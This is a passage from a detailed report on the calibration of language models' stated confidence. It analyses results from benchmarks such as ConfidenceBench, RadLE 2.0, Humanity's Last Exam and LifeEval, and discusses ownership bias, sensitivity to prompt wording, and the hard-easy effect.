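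Fifty questions test spatial reasoning, for example where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Fifty need careful arithmetic, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The remaining fifty are "unknowable", such as the colour of a certain street kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. These questions have true answers, but a model without access to the relevant facts can only guess, so it should state about 25% confidence. The prompt helps by explaining that 25 means a random guess among the four options.

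A blind guesser who always states 25% has an expected Brier score of 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse, but this baseline is hard to beat. If a model is better than chance and always states its exact accuracy $a$, its expected score is $a(1-a)$, which is below 0.1875 only when accuracy exceeds 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69% of the questions correctly and scored 0.213. Its answers are more useful than the guesser's, but its score is worse because the guesser's failures are easier to predict.

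Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. It was right 55% of the time and gave nearly all its answers a confidence either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was also the most accurate model, at 82.7%, against 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone are weak support for this, since the two models tie to three decimal places and Gemini's score had a standard deviation of 0.012 across runs. A smoothed version of ECE, calculated without bins, separates them better, at 0.059 for Claude and 0.115 for Gemini.

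One can also compare each model with a flat version of itself, which gives the same answers but always states the model's average accuracy as its confidence. By Murphy's decomposition, the flat version's Brier score minus the model's own equals resolution minus the reliability term. The difference is positive when the variation in a model's confidence improves its score more than miscalibration worsens it. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

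| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Flat version's score | Gain over flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | +0.079 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | +0.040 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | +0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | +0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | +0.041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | +0.024 |
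| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | +0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gets more of its score from accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6, which gets more from its stated confidence. For each of the bottom three models, a user would have done as well or better by ignoring the stated confidence and assuming the model's average accuracy for every answer.

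The same calculation shows how much of the improvement between versions came from higher accuracy. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5, the Brier score fell by 0.042 and the flat score by 0.030, so most of the improvement came from higher accuracy. From 4.5 to 4.6, the Brier score fell by another 0.046, but higher accuracy accounts for only 0.008 of that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5 and still scored much better, so the confidence itself improved in both upgrades to 4.6. Newer releases don't always improve in this way, though. Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models.

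The mixture of categories makes part of this task easy. One human volunteer, who answered all 200 questions with internet access and a minute for each, scored 0.105. The volunteer was right on 92% of the spatial questions, 88% of the mathematics, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable questions. (These figures average 66%, but the paper gives the volunteer's overall accuracy as 70.5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.) Someone with those four accuracies who stated the category's average as their confidence on each question would gain 0.068 over stating the same confidence on every question. A good score on ConfidenceBench may therefore show mainly that a model can recognise a question's category, which is easier than telling which of its answers within a category are wrong.

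On the unknowable questions, the high-performing models' stated confidence was about 25%, but their answers were right far more often than that. This made them underconfident, which is a safer error than overconfidence. Either the wrong options contain clues to the answer, or the models have more information about these objects than the question-writer expected, so the label "unknowable" isn't quite accurate.

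### Radiology cases with points off for confident errors

ConfidenceBench has only one human tester. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested frontier models against human radiologists. In 2026, their laboratory at Ashoka University in India released a second version that also scores confidence.

RadLE 2.0 is a radiology benchmark of 200 cases. It was used to test 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. For each case, a model either gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". At high confidence, a correct diagnosis earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number. "I don't know" scores zero. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge, also deducts points for wrong answers.

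The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and came close to the radiologists on the share of correct diagnoses. It scored at most 758, at least 230 points below the radiologists, so its confidence must account for most of the difference. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third index, which measures whether a system hands uncertain cases to a specialist.

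Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and models built for medicine did badly because, as Kalai and colleagues would predict, they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. The researchers found that several models would have scored much better if they had declined more often.

The scoring rule deserves a closer look, because it isn't a proper scoring rule in the sense explained earlier. Suppose a confidence level is worth $s$ points, gained if the diagnosis is right and lost if it is wrong. A diagnosis with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

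$$sq - s(1-q) = s(2q-1).$$

Answering raises the expected score when $q$ is above one half. The expected score then also grows with $s$, so a model that is 60% sure does best to claim the highest confidence. If gains and losses match at every level, as The Decoder's description suggests, the main index rewards a model for knowing which cases it is more likely to get right than wrong. It does not reward the model for honestly distinguishing 60% confidence from 95%, a difference a doctor would want to know about.

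In the first version of the test, radiologists diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly and the best model about 30%. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had outperformed radiology trainees. Radiologists still had a clear lead on the second version's main index.

### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

*Humanity's Last Exam* covers a longer period and many more models. Scale AI, a data company, built it with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation. It has 2,500 expert-level questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, about a quarter of them multiple choice. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and also gives a calibration error for most of them. This error resembles ECE, except that it squares the difference in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end,

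$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2},$$

so that large gaps count for more.

When the exam first appeared in 2025, every model tested had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80 points. Part of this was inevitable, because the organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance). Selecting questions this way makes even a well-calibrated model look overconfident. In the earlier table of ten answers, the calibration gap was +0.10. Keeping only the four questions that the model got wrong would give a mean confidence of 0.65, an accuracy of 0 and a gap of +0.65, with no change to the model. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions, so later models' calibration errors are better evidence of overconfidence.

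Errors in the answer key have the same effect, because a model that confidently gives a correct answer is marked wrong. According to the February 2026 version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, a July 2025 investigation by FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers partly replicated this finding. On 17 September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released an updated version of HLE-Rolling, a revised edition that corrects errors and replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

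On the current leaderboard for the original exam, the top model has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39. The second has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of 20. The table adds some named models from Scale's figures of 1 May 2026, taken from a later version of the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. Its last column is 100 minus the accuracy, which is the error a model with that accuracy would have if it always claimed 100% confidence.

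| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the current leaderboard | 54.8 | 39 | 45 |
| Second on the current leaderboard | 46.5 | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error of 51 is far lower than the early models' errors, which were above 80 at the launch. But it would have had almost the same error if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Its improvement over the early models comes from answering more questions correctly.

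This is fairly typical of the leaderboard. The 22 models with accuracy below 10% average 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 80. The 11 models with accuracy above 30% and a published calibration error average 41% accuracy and an error of 45. The stronger group is thus 35 points more accurate, and its error is 35 points lower. On average, that reduction in error is about what higher accuracy alone would produce if the stronger models expressed as much confidence as the weaker ones.

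Individual models vary widely around the average. The second-ranked model and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have almost identical accuracies, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 respectively. The second-ranked model must be stating lower confidence, at least on many questions. These figures don't show whether it does so on the questions it gets wrong.

Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier case of this kind in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, compared with 83 for its predecessor, o1. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with random numbers between 0 and 100, kept the answers the same, and recalculated the error. For o3, the random numbers gave an error of 36, which was not significantly worse than the original 34. A plot of accuracy against stated confidence showed no strong relationship, and o3's stated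 confidence was spread almost evenly over the whole scale. On an exam where most answers are wrong, any model that states lower confidence gets a lower calibration error, even if its confidence is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

To see whether o3 was less confident everywhere, Han and colleagues also used GSM8K, a set of simple math word problems that all four of their models solve almost perfectly.

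| Model | Accuracy on the exam (%) | Stated confidence on the exam (%) | Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Stated confidence on GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 96.4 | 100 |
| o3-mini (text only on the exam) | 13.4 | 96 | 96.2 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 18.1 | 77 | 96.9 | 99 |
| o3 | 20.3 | 55 | 96.7 | 84 |

On the easy GSM8K problems, o3 was underconfident, with a calibration error of 24, compared with 3 or 4 for the other models. Its better calibration on the exam therefore came partly from being less confident in general. Its confidence did respond somewhat to difficulty, averaging 29 points lower on the exam than on GSM8K, but its accuracy was 76 points lower. For o1, accuracy was 88 points lower on the exam and confidence only 7 points lower. This is close to the invented model with flat confidence, except that o1's confidence was far too high for the hard questions.

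(The calibration errors on the exam are a point or two smaller than the differences between mean confidence and accuracy in the table. Mathematically they should be at least as large, so small differences in the published errors mean little.)

Testing a model on only a very easy dataset and a very hard one can't show at what difficulty between them its confidence stops matching its accuracy. Han and colleagues wanted reasoning questions of intermediate difficulty, and question sets such as LifeEval are more deliberately designed to vary in difficulty.

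### Averages from a single round of testing

On these benchmarks, more capable models usually have a smaller gap between stated confidence and accuracy, but much of the difference comes from their higher accuracy. The gains of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on ConfidenceBench are the clearest signs that confidence itself became more informative, but they provide little information about how the upgrades affected questions that earlier versions answered reliably.

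As with the invented upgrade earlier, a new version can have a higher average accuracy and still get questions wrong that the old version got right. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 74.5% and Opus 4.6 had 76.0%. If each had answered every question once, the upgrade could have kept every correct answer, or it could have turned as many as 24% of all the questions from right to wrong.

ConfidenceBench has three replies per question from each model, which would be enough for a rough comparison of reliable regions, but the paper reports only averages, not results for each question. The averages are also uncertain. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about three points from the choice of questions alone. The reported spread between runs doesn't include this error, because every run uses the same questions.

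Most questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* are public, so later models may have been trained on some of them. Scale keeps a private set to check for this, but the leaderboard does not include results for it. A newer model's higher accuracy may therefore come from better reasoning or from familiarity with the questions. That familiarity could also explain a smaller calibration gap.

Finally, a user whose questions differ from the benchmark's will meet a different gap, like the lawyer in the four-domain example.

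### Changing the wording changes the confidence

All these figures come from a particular prompt, and a different prompt can change them. When Han and colleagues asked o3 to explain its confidence score as well as its answer, its mean confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, while its accuracy hardly changed. o3 still didn't supply the explanation, but it stopped giving scores below 50%.

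Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested this more systematically with nine models, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to GPT-4o. They kept each answer fixed and asked in seven ways how confident the model was. Some prompts changed the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100% or 0 to 10), some changed the key word from "probability" to "certainty" or "confidence", and some offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Xia and colleagues converted all the replies to a common scale and measured how much they varied.

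Of the five kinds of confidence estimate in the study, stated confidence varied most when the prompt changed. In one example, GPT-4o's stated confidence in the same answer ranged from 5% to 95%. The average variation was much smaller, and larger models such as GPT-4o varied less than the OLMo models. But a user who accepts answers only at 90% confidence or above might accept or reject the same answer depending on whether the prompt uses the word "certainty".

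Xia and colleagues also tested whether confidence depends on the content of an answer by sampling different answers to one question and asking for the confidence in each. Stated confidence did worse on this test than random numbers would. Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model gave at least 85% confidence to every answer about the genre of the sitcom *Amen*, including drama and reggae. Its confidence seems to have reflected how answerable the question was more than whether the answer was right.

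How bad this is depends on what the confidence is for. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues construct an estimator based only on the exact difficulty of each question, not on the answer. It has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, but they regard it as uninformative because it can't distinguish between answers to the same question. Someone choosing between two conflicting answers needs that sensitivity. But the estimator would be ideal for finding the reliable region, and so for deciding which questions to hand to the model, because its number is the pass probability.

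### Who gave the answer

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families a multiple-choice question with a proposed answer. The same answer appeared either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. The model then said how likely the answer was to be correct.

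Every model was more confident when the answer was presented as its own. The average difference was 18 points when models gave percentages and 27 when they used phrases from "very low" to "very high". The difference varied widely between models. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its percentage by 35 points, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by only 1.5.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias" and suggest a simple remedy, which is to move the model's answer to the user's turn before asking for confidence. This lowered ECE by an average of 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The improvement should be interpreted with care because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are wrong. Mean accuracy is therefore 25% by construction, and the models were heavily overconfident, so almost any change that lowers their confidence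 will reduce ECE. The Brier score improved as well, but lower confidence also improves that score when most answers are wrong. AUROC would show whether the remedy also helps a model separate right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and Kang found a weaker version of the same tendency when they didn't tell models who wrote the answers. They gave five open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answers to rate. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own answer about 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the dataset's reference answer.

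The models were poor judges of supplied answers in general. On average, they gave the reference answer only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs, and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. Spelling had a larger effect. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that accepts several spellings of each answer, changing from one accepted form to the dataset's main form raised confidence by 11 points.

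### Answers that a program can't read

Researchers usually use a program to extract the answer and the confidence from each reply, and it can fail at either. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) checked for these failures in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, an audit of small open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks with five prompt versions each, and ran 500 examples for every combination of model, benchmark and prompt.

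The main results on confidence come from five models. On MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, they answered 16% to 29% of questions correctly and stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. All five were still overconfident when a second prompt asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On the easier benchmarks, stated confidence was not consistently worse calibrated than token probabilities, and for some models it was better calibrated. The severe calibration failures were on the hard questions, as with o1.

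These figures include only prompts for which the program could read a confidence in at least 80% of the replies. Mistral-7B failed that condition on one paraphrased prompt for every benchmark. The program could read a confidence in 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and in 0.6% on a news classification set. It usually passed with other prompts. Averaging over all the prompts would have given a rate of 60% to 70% and hidden that one prompt produced almost no data.

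Researchers handle missing confidence ratings differently, which affects their results. Karmakar and Chatterjee leave out combinations with too many unreadable replies, while Kim and Kang drop only the individual replies. ffrench-Constant and colleagues count each one as a random guess at 25%, because leaving them out would favour models that refuse difficult questions. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time on ConfidenceBench. Most refusals in the OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 families were on word lookups, where models often declined to reproduce text from copyrighted books. The scoring treats these copyright refusals as if the model had admitted it didn't know the answer.

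Misreading the models' answers can distort results even more. Karmakar and Chatterjee's usual program took the first character of a reply as the chosen option. When a prompt asked the models to reason first, replies began with words such as "The" or "Let", and the program marked them wrong. Accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge appeared to fall from 70–90% to 10–20%. A program that searched the same replies for the final answer recovered almost 94% of the loss, and another repair recovered all of it. If someone had calculated a calibration gap from the original program's marks, a model that was right 80% of the time and stated 80% confidence would have looked overconfident by more than 60 points.

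### Stated confidence and the probabilities inside the model

Kim and Kang tested whether token probabilities are a more stable alternative to stated confidence. They kept a model's answer, its stated confidence and the mark for correctness fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. In one version, this text was the bare question. In another, it was the full prompt the model had originally answered, which asked for a guess and a probability.

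They did this for five models on four datasets, which gives 20 settings. For identical answers, the average token score rose from 0.15 after the bare question to 0.73 after the full prompt. The order of the scores also changed, and their AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while the AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.70. A researcher would therefore conclude that stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than the token score if they used the bare question, but worse if they used the full prompt.

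On ECE, the average difference between the two kinds of confidence was 0.304 after the bare question, and the change of context moved it by 0.287. The better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes too large for sampling noise to explain. Most of the movement came from the instructions in the prompt. When Kim and Kang compared the full prompt with one that asked only for a short answer, the average shift was only 0.113, and no reversal was clear enough to count. The formula for ECE mattered least, moving the result by at most 0.027. Kim and Kang advise publishing the whole prompt and setting any threshold under the prompt that will be in use.

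*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study in this report that compares models' stated confidence with their internal probabilities. The researchers tested 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks, asking each model for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 10. They compared this number with the probability that the model gave its chosen option, relative to the other options.

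The correlation between the two kinds of confidence averaged only 0.135 across individual questions. It was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged each kind over all the questions in each combination of task, model and prompt. But a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs the two to agree on that answer.

Much of the weakness comes from the narrow range of the stated numbers. Smaller models without instruction training often answered 8 or 10 whatever the question. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, stated high confidence and had token probabilities near 1, so neither measure varied enough to show a strong relationship. Models that used more of the scale often ranked their answers more in line with their internal probabilities, but their numbers were not necessarily calibrated. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 for instruction-tuned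 models and 0.191 for their untuned counterparts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried putting praise or criticism before the question. These cues could raise stated confidence without bringing it closer to the internal probabilities. Sample answers with varied confidence scores helped more, as long as the model didn't then give the same score every time.

A model's stated and internal confidence can agree even when its answers are inaccurate. In a task called Ruin Names, a model picks the humorous alteration of a famous name. The models did relatively badly at it, but their stated and internal confidence agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have followed how familiar a name looked, including when the model chose the wrong one.

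## Experiments that vary how hard the question is

Han and colleagues tested o3 on only two sets of questions, one very easy and one very hard. Michael and colleagues used question sets that cover more of the range of difficulty, including LifeEval, which they built so that they could set the difficulty of each question. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025.

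On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of nine points. Averages calculated from the paper's detailed tables are lower, about 81% and 72%, but the gap is the same. As in the four-domain example, the average combines overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows the mean over all 11 models on four of the sets.

| Question set | Content | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration gap (points) |
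|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |

The models were slightly more confident about the logic puzzles than about the reading passages, although they did far worse on the puzzles. Claude Haiku 3 comes closest to the invented model with flat confidence, averaging 67% on both sets while getting 88% of the reading questions and 29% of the puzzles right. GPT-4o averaged 79% confidence on the reading questions and 86% on the puzzles, but its accuracy was 93% on the reading questions and 36% on the puzzles.

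The puzzles were hard for seven of the 11 models, which got between 29% and 45% of them right, and easy for the other four, which got at least 95%. The weaker seven were overconfident by an average of 41 points, and the stronger four were underconfident by 2. The researchers removed every puzzle that at least one model had failed to answer in a readable form, which left only 86 of the original 230. Each model's accuracy is therefore uncertain by several points, but that is small compared with the 41-point gap.

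In another set, HaluEval, models receive an answer that is deliberately false about half the time and only estimate how likely that answer is to be correct. Only 52% of the answers were true. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, and o3's was 54%. The prompt presented the answers as the models' own, so the ownership bias described earlier may have raised some of these figures.

### Guessing when someone will die

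Comparing question sets is a weak way to test the effect of difficulty, because logic puzzles differ from reading passages in much more than how hard they are. LifeEval keeps the task the same and changes only its difficulty.

Each question describes a person by sex and an age they have already reached, such as an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the probability that the guess is off by no more than 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the question.

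To check the stated probability, Michael and colleagues used life tables from the US Social Security Administration. These give $q_i$, the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. To die at age $i$, a person now aged $a$ must survive every year before it. The chance that a guess of $k$ is within $r$ years of the truth is therefore

$$P(k,r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} q_i \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1-q_j).$$

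Suppose that a woman has reached 97, and that the chance of dying is 25% at 97, 28% at 98 and 30% at 99 (the figures are invented). A guess of 98 is within one year of the truth with probability

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.28 + 0.75 \times 0.72 \times 0.30 = 0.622,$$

so a model that guesses 98 should state about 62%.

Even the best possible guess is uncertain, so the researchers measure difficulty as 1 minus the highest probability of being right that any guess could achieve. The best guesses would be right 56.8% of the time over the whole set.

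At a distance of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but their accuracy was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5% confidence and their accuracy was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 points while accuracy rose by 82. The models were overconfident on the harder questions and underconfident on the easier ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. They didn't need to work out which questions were harder, because the distance was written in each question.

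### A slope that measures flatness

Michael and colleagues fitted a line to each model's overconfidence as difficulty increases. The slope of this line shows how flat the model's confidence is. Let $d$ be the difficulty of a question and suppose the model always makes the best guess, so that its accuracy is $1-d$. If its confidence starts at $s_0$ and falls by $b$ for each unit of difficulty, its overconfidence is

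$$(s_0 - bd) - (1-d) = (s_0 - 1) + (1-b)\,d.$$

The slope is $1-b$. It is 1 when a model's confidence doesn't change with difficulty ($b=0$) and 0 when its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy ($b=1$).

The researchers divided the models into five *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six ordinary chat models. The chat models had a mean slope of 0.732, so their confidence fell by only about 27 points when difficulty rose by 100. The reasoning models had a mean slope of 0.168, so theirs fell by about 83 points.

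| Model | Type | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Hard-easy slope | Replies showing clear knowledge of the life tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
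| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

All the models except the smallest Llama guessed about equally well, with accuracies between 53.0% and 54.5%. The differences in their calibration must therefore come from their stated confidence, whereas much of the improvement in calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam* came from higher accuracy.

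Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with difficulty (its slope was 0.996). No belief about human lifespans could justify this, because a guess is as likely to be within one year of the truth as within 20 only if it could never be off by an amount in between. GPT-4o's problem is less obvious because it was overconfident by only 5 points on average. Its slope of 0.604 means its confidence was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

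The reasoning models' advantage is less certain than the means suggest, because the life tables are public and some models may have learned them in training. A model that has memorized the tables can calculate the right confidence without any sense of its own uncertainty. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to look for signs of such memorization in the models' written reasoning, and it found clear signs in over 70% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the lowest slopes.

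Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence that a model can adjust its confidence to difficulty without having memorised the answers. It showed almost no knowledge of the tables, and its slope was still 0.177 on the 692 questions where the check found no trace of that knowledge. The corresponding slopes were 0.598 for GPT-4o and 0.990 for Claude Haiku 3. It is unclear whether reasoning is responsible, because these models also differ in age, size and training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers classed as a chat model, has a slope close to o3's.

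A model that does well on LifeEval may also still do badly where difficulty is harder to see. Claude Sonnet 3.7 could adjust its confidence to a distance written in the question, but it was overconfident by 39 points on the logic puzzles because it didn't account for how often it got them wrong.

The reasoning models also gave more precise numbers. On LifeEval, 61% of their confidence figures were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% for the chat models. The average correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

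On the other question sets, Michael and colleagues also compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and the two Llama models. Stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE. But the comparison is biased against token probabilities, because the models explained their reasoning before answering. Once an explanation has named option C, the token "C" is very likely to follow, whether or not C is correct.

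### How much of the effect is a statistical artefact

Psychologists have known about the hard-easy effect in people since at least 1977. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation is statistical, citing Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994). On this view, confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy when questions become harder or easier. The effect then appears without any special tendency to be too sure about hard questions.

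An invented example shows how. Half of a model's questions are easy, with a pass probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with a pass probability of 0.5. The model can tell which kind it is facing only three times out of four. Among the questions that look easy to it, three quarters really are, so its accuracy there is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.80.$$

A hypothetical model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. It judges a question's difficulty correctly three times out of four, so it is right on 80% of the questions that look easy to it and 60% of those that look hard. If it states those percentages as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But its stated confidence averages 75% on the questions that are actually easy and 65% on those that are actually hard. It is therefore underconfident by 15 points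 on easy questions and overconfident by 15 on hard ones, even though its stated confidence is the best estimate it can make from how hard each question looks.

So a hard-easy effect is not in itself evidence of bias, and recalibration can't remove this one, just as it couldn't help the flat model earlier. This explanation is another reason to be cautious about tests that consist mostly of hard questions. Someone who tested this model only on the hard half would find it overconfident by 15 points. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of their own questions contributes to the nine-point gap.

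The explanation works less well for LifeEval, which uses known probabilities and states the main source of difficulty in the question, so a model doesn't have to infer the difficulty from a vague impression. Random errors in the stated number wouldn't produce a slope near 1, because errors that are as often too high as too low leave the average at each distance almost unchanged. (Near 10%, errors can be larger upwards than downwards, but only very large ones could raise the average to 34%.) The models' slopes also range from 0.05 to almost 1 on the same questions, so the test doesn't produce the effect in every model.

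### Questions that people find easy

Someone who doesn't trust a model's stated confidence might give it only questions that she finds easy. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) examined whether this would be safe. The study tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: OpenAI's GPT series up to GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience scientific collaboration. The results describe older models, but the method is still relevant to current ones.

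The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a certain distance of another city, answered science questions, and transformed text, for instance by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers used estimates from human volunteers to score each question from 0 to 100 according to how many people would probably fail it. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35, while a 16-letter anagram scored about 97. They asked every model each question in 15 wordings and classified about 4.2 million replies as correct, incorrect or *avoidant*, meaning that the reply didn't answer the question.

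Models usually got more questions wrong as the questions became harder for humans, but on most tasks they made errors at every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and showed little clear gain on easy ones. The only safe area the researchers found was science questions up to medium difficulty, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

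The newer models gave more correct answers, so the title's claim that models became "less reliable" can mislead. The paper's criticism is that the errors did not become confined to questions that people would recognise as hard. The reliable region may have grown, but its boundary didn't match what people find difficult.

Avoidance also fell, and almost vanished in GPT-4. Newer models gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that earlier models had avoided. Avoidance did not increase much with difficulty, as it would if models declined the questions they were likely to get wrong.

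Part of this fall is less worrying than it seems, because Zhou and colleagues counted irrelevant or unusable text as avoidance, and early models produced a lot of it. Such text doesn't show that a model can detect the limits of its knowledge. Among avoidant replies, the share that gave lack of knowledge as the reason was higher in later models. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but there were too few such replies to make up for the overall drop.

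A second group of volunteers checked some of the models' replies. If people reliably noticed errors on easy questions, they could safely delegate those questions to imperfect models. The volunteers noticed errors reliably enough only on easy additions and many anagrams, where checking an answer takes little effort. On hard questions, they often accepted wrong answers even though they could see the question was hard. Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution.

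### Objections, and examples from later models

Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia, one of several outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), thought the study well done. But he doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long additions, which are particularly difficult for the models. His objection limits what the error rates mean for everyday use, but it doesn't affect the finding that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide on these tasks.

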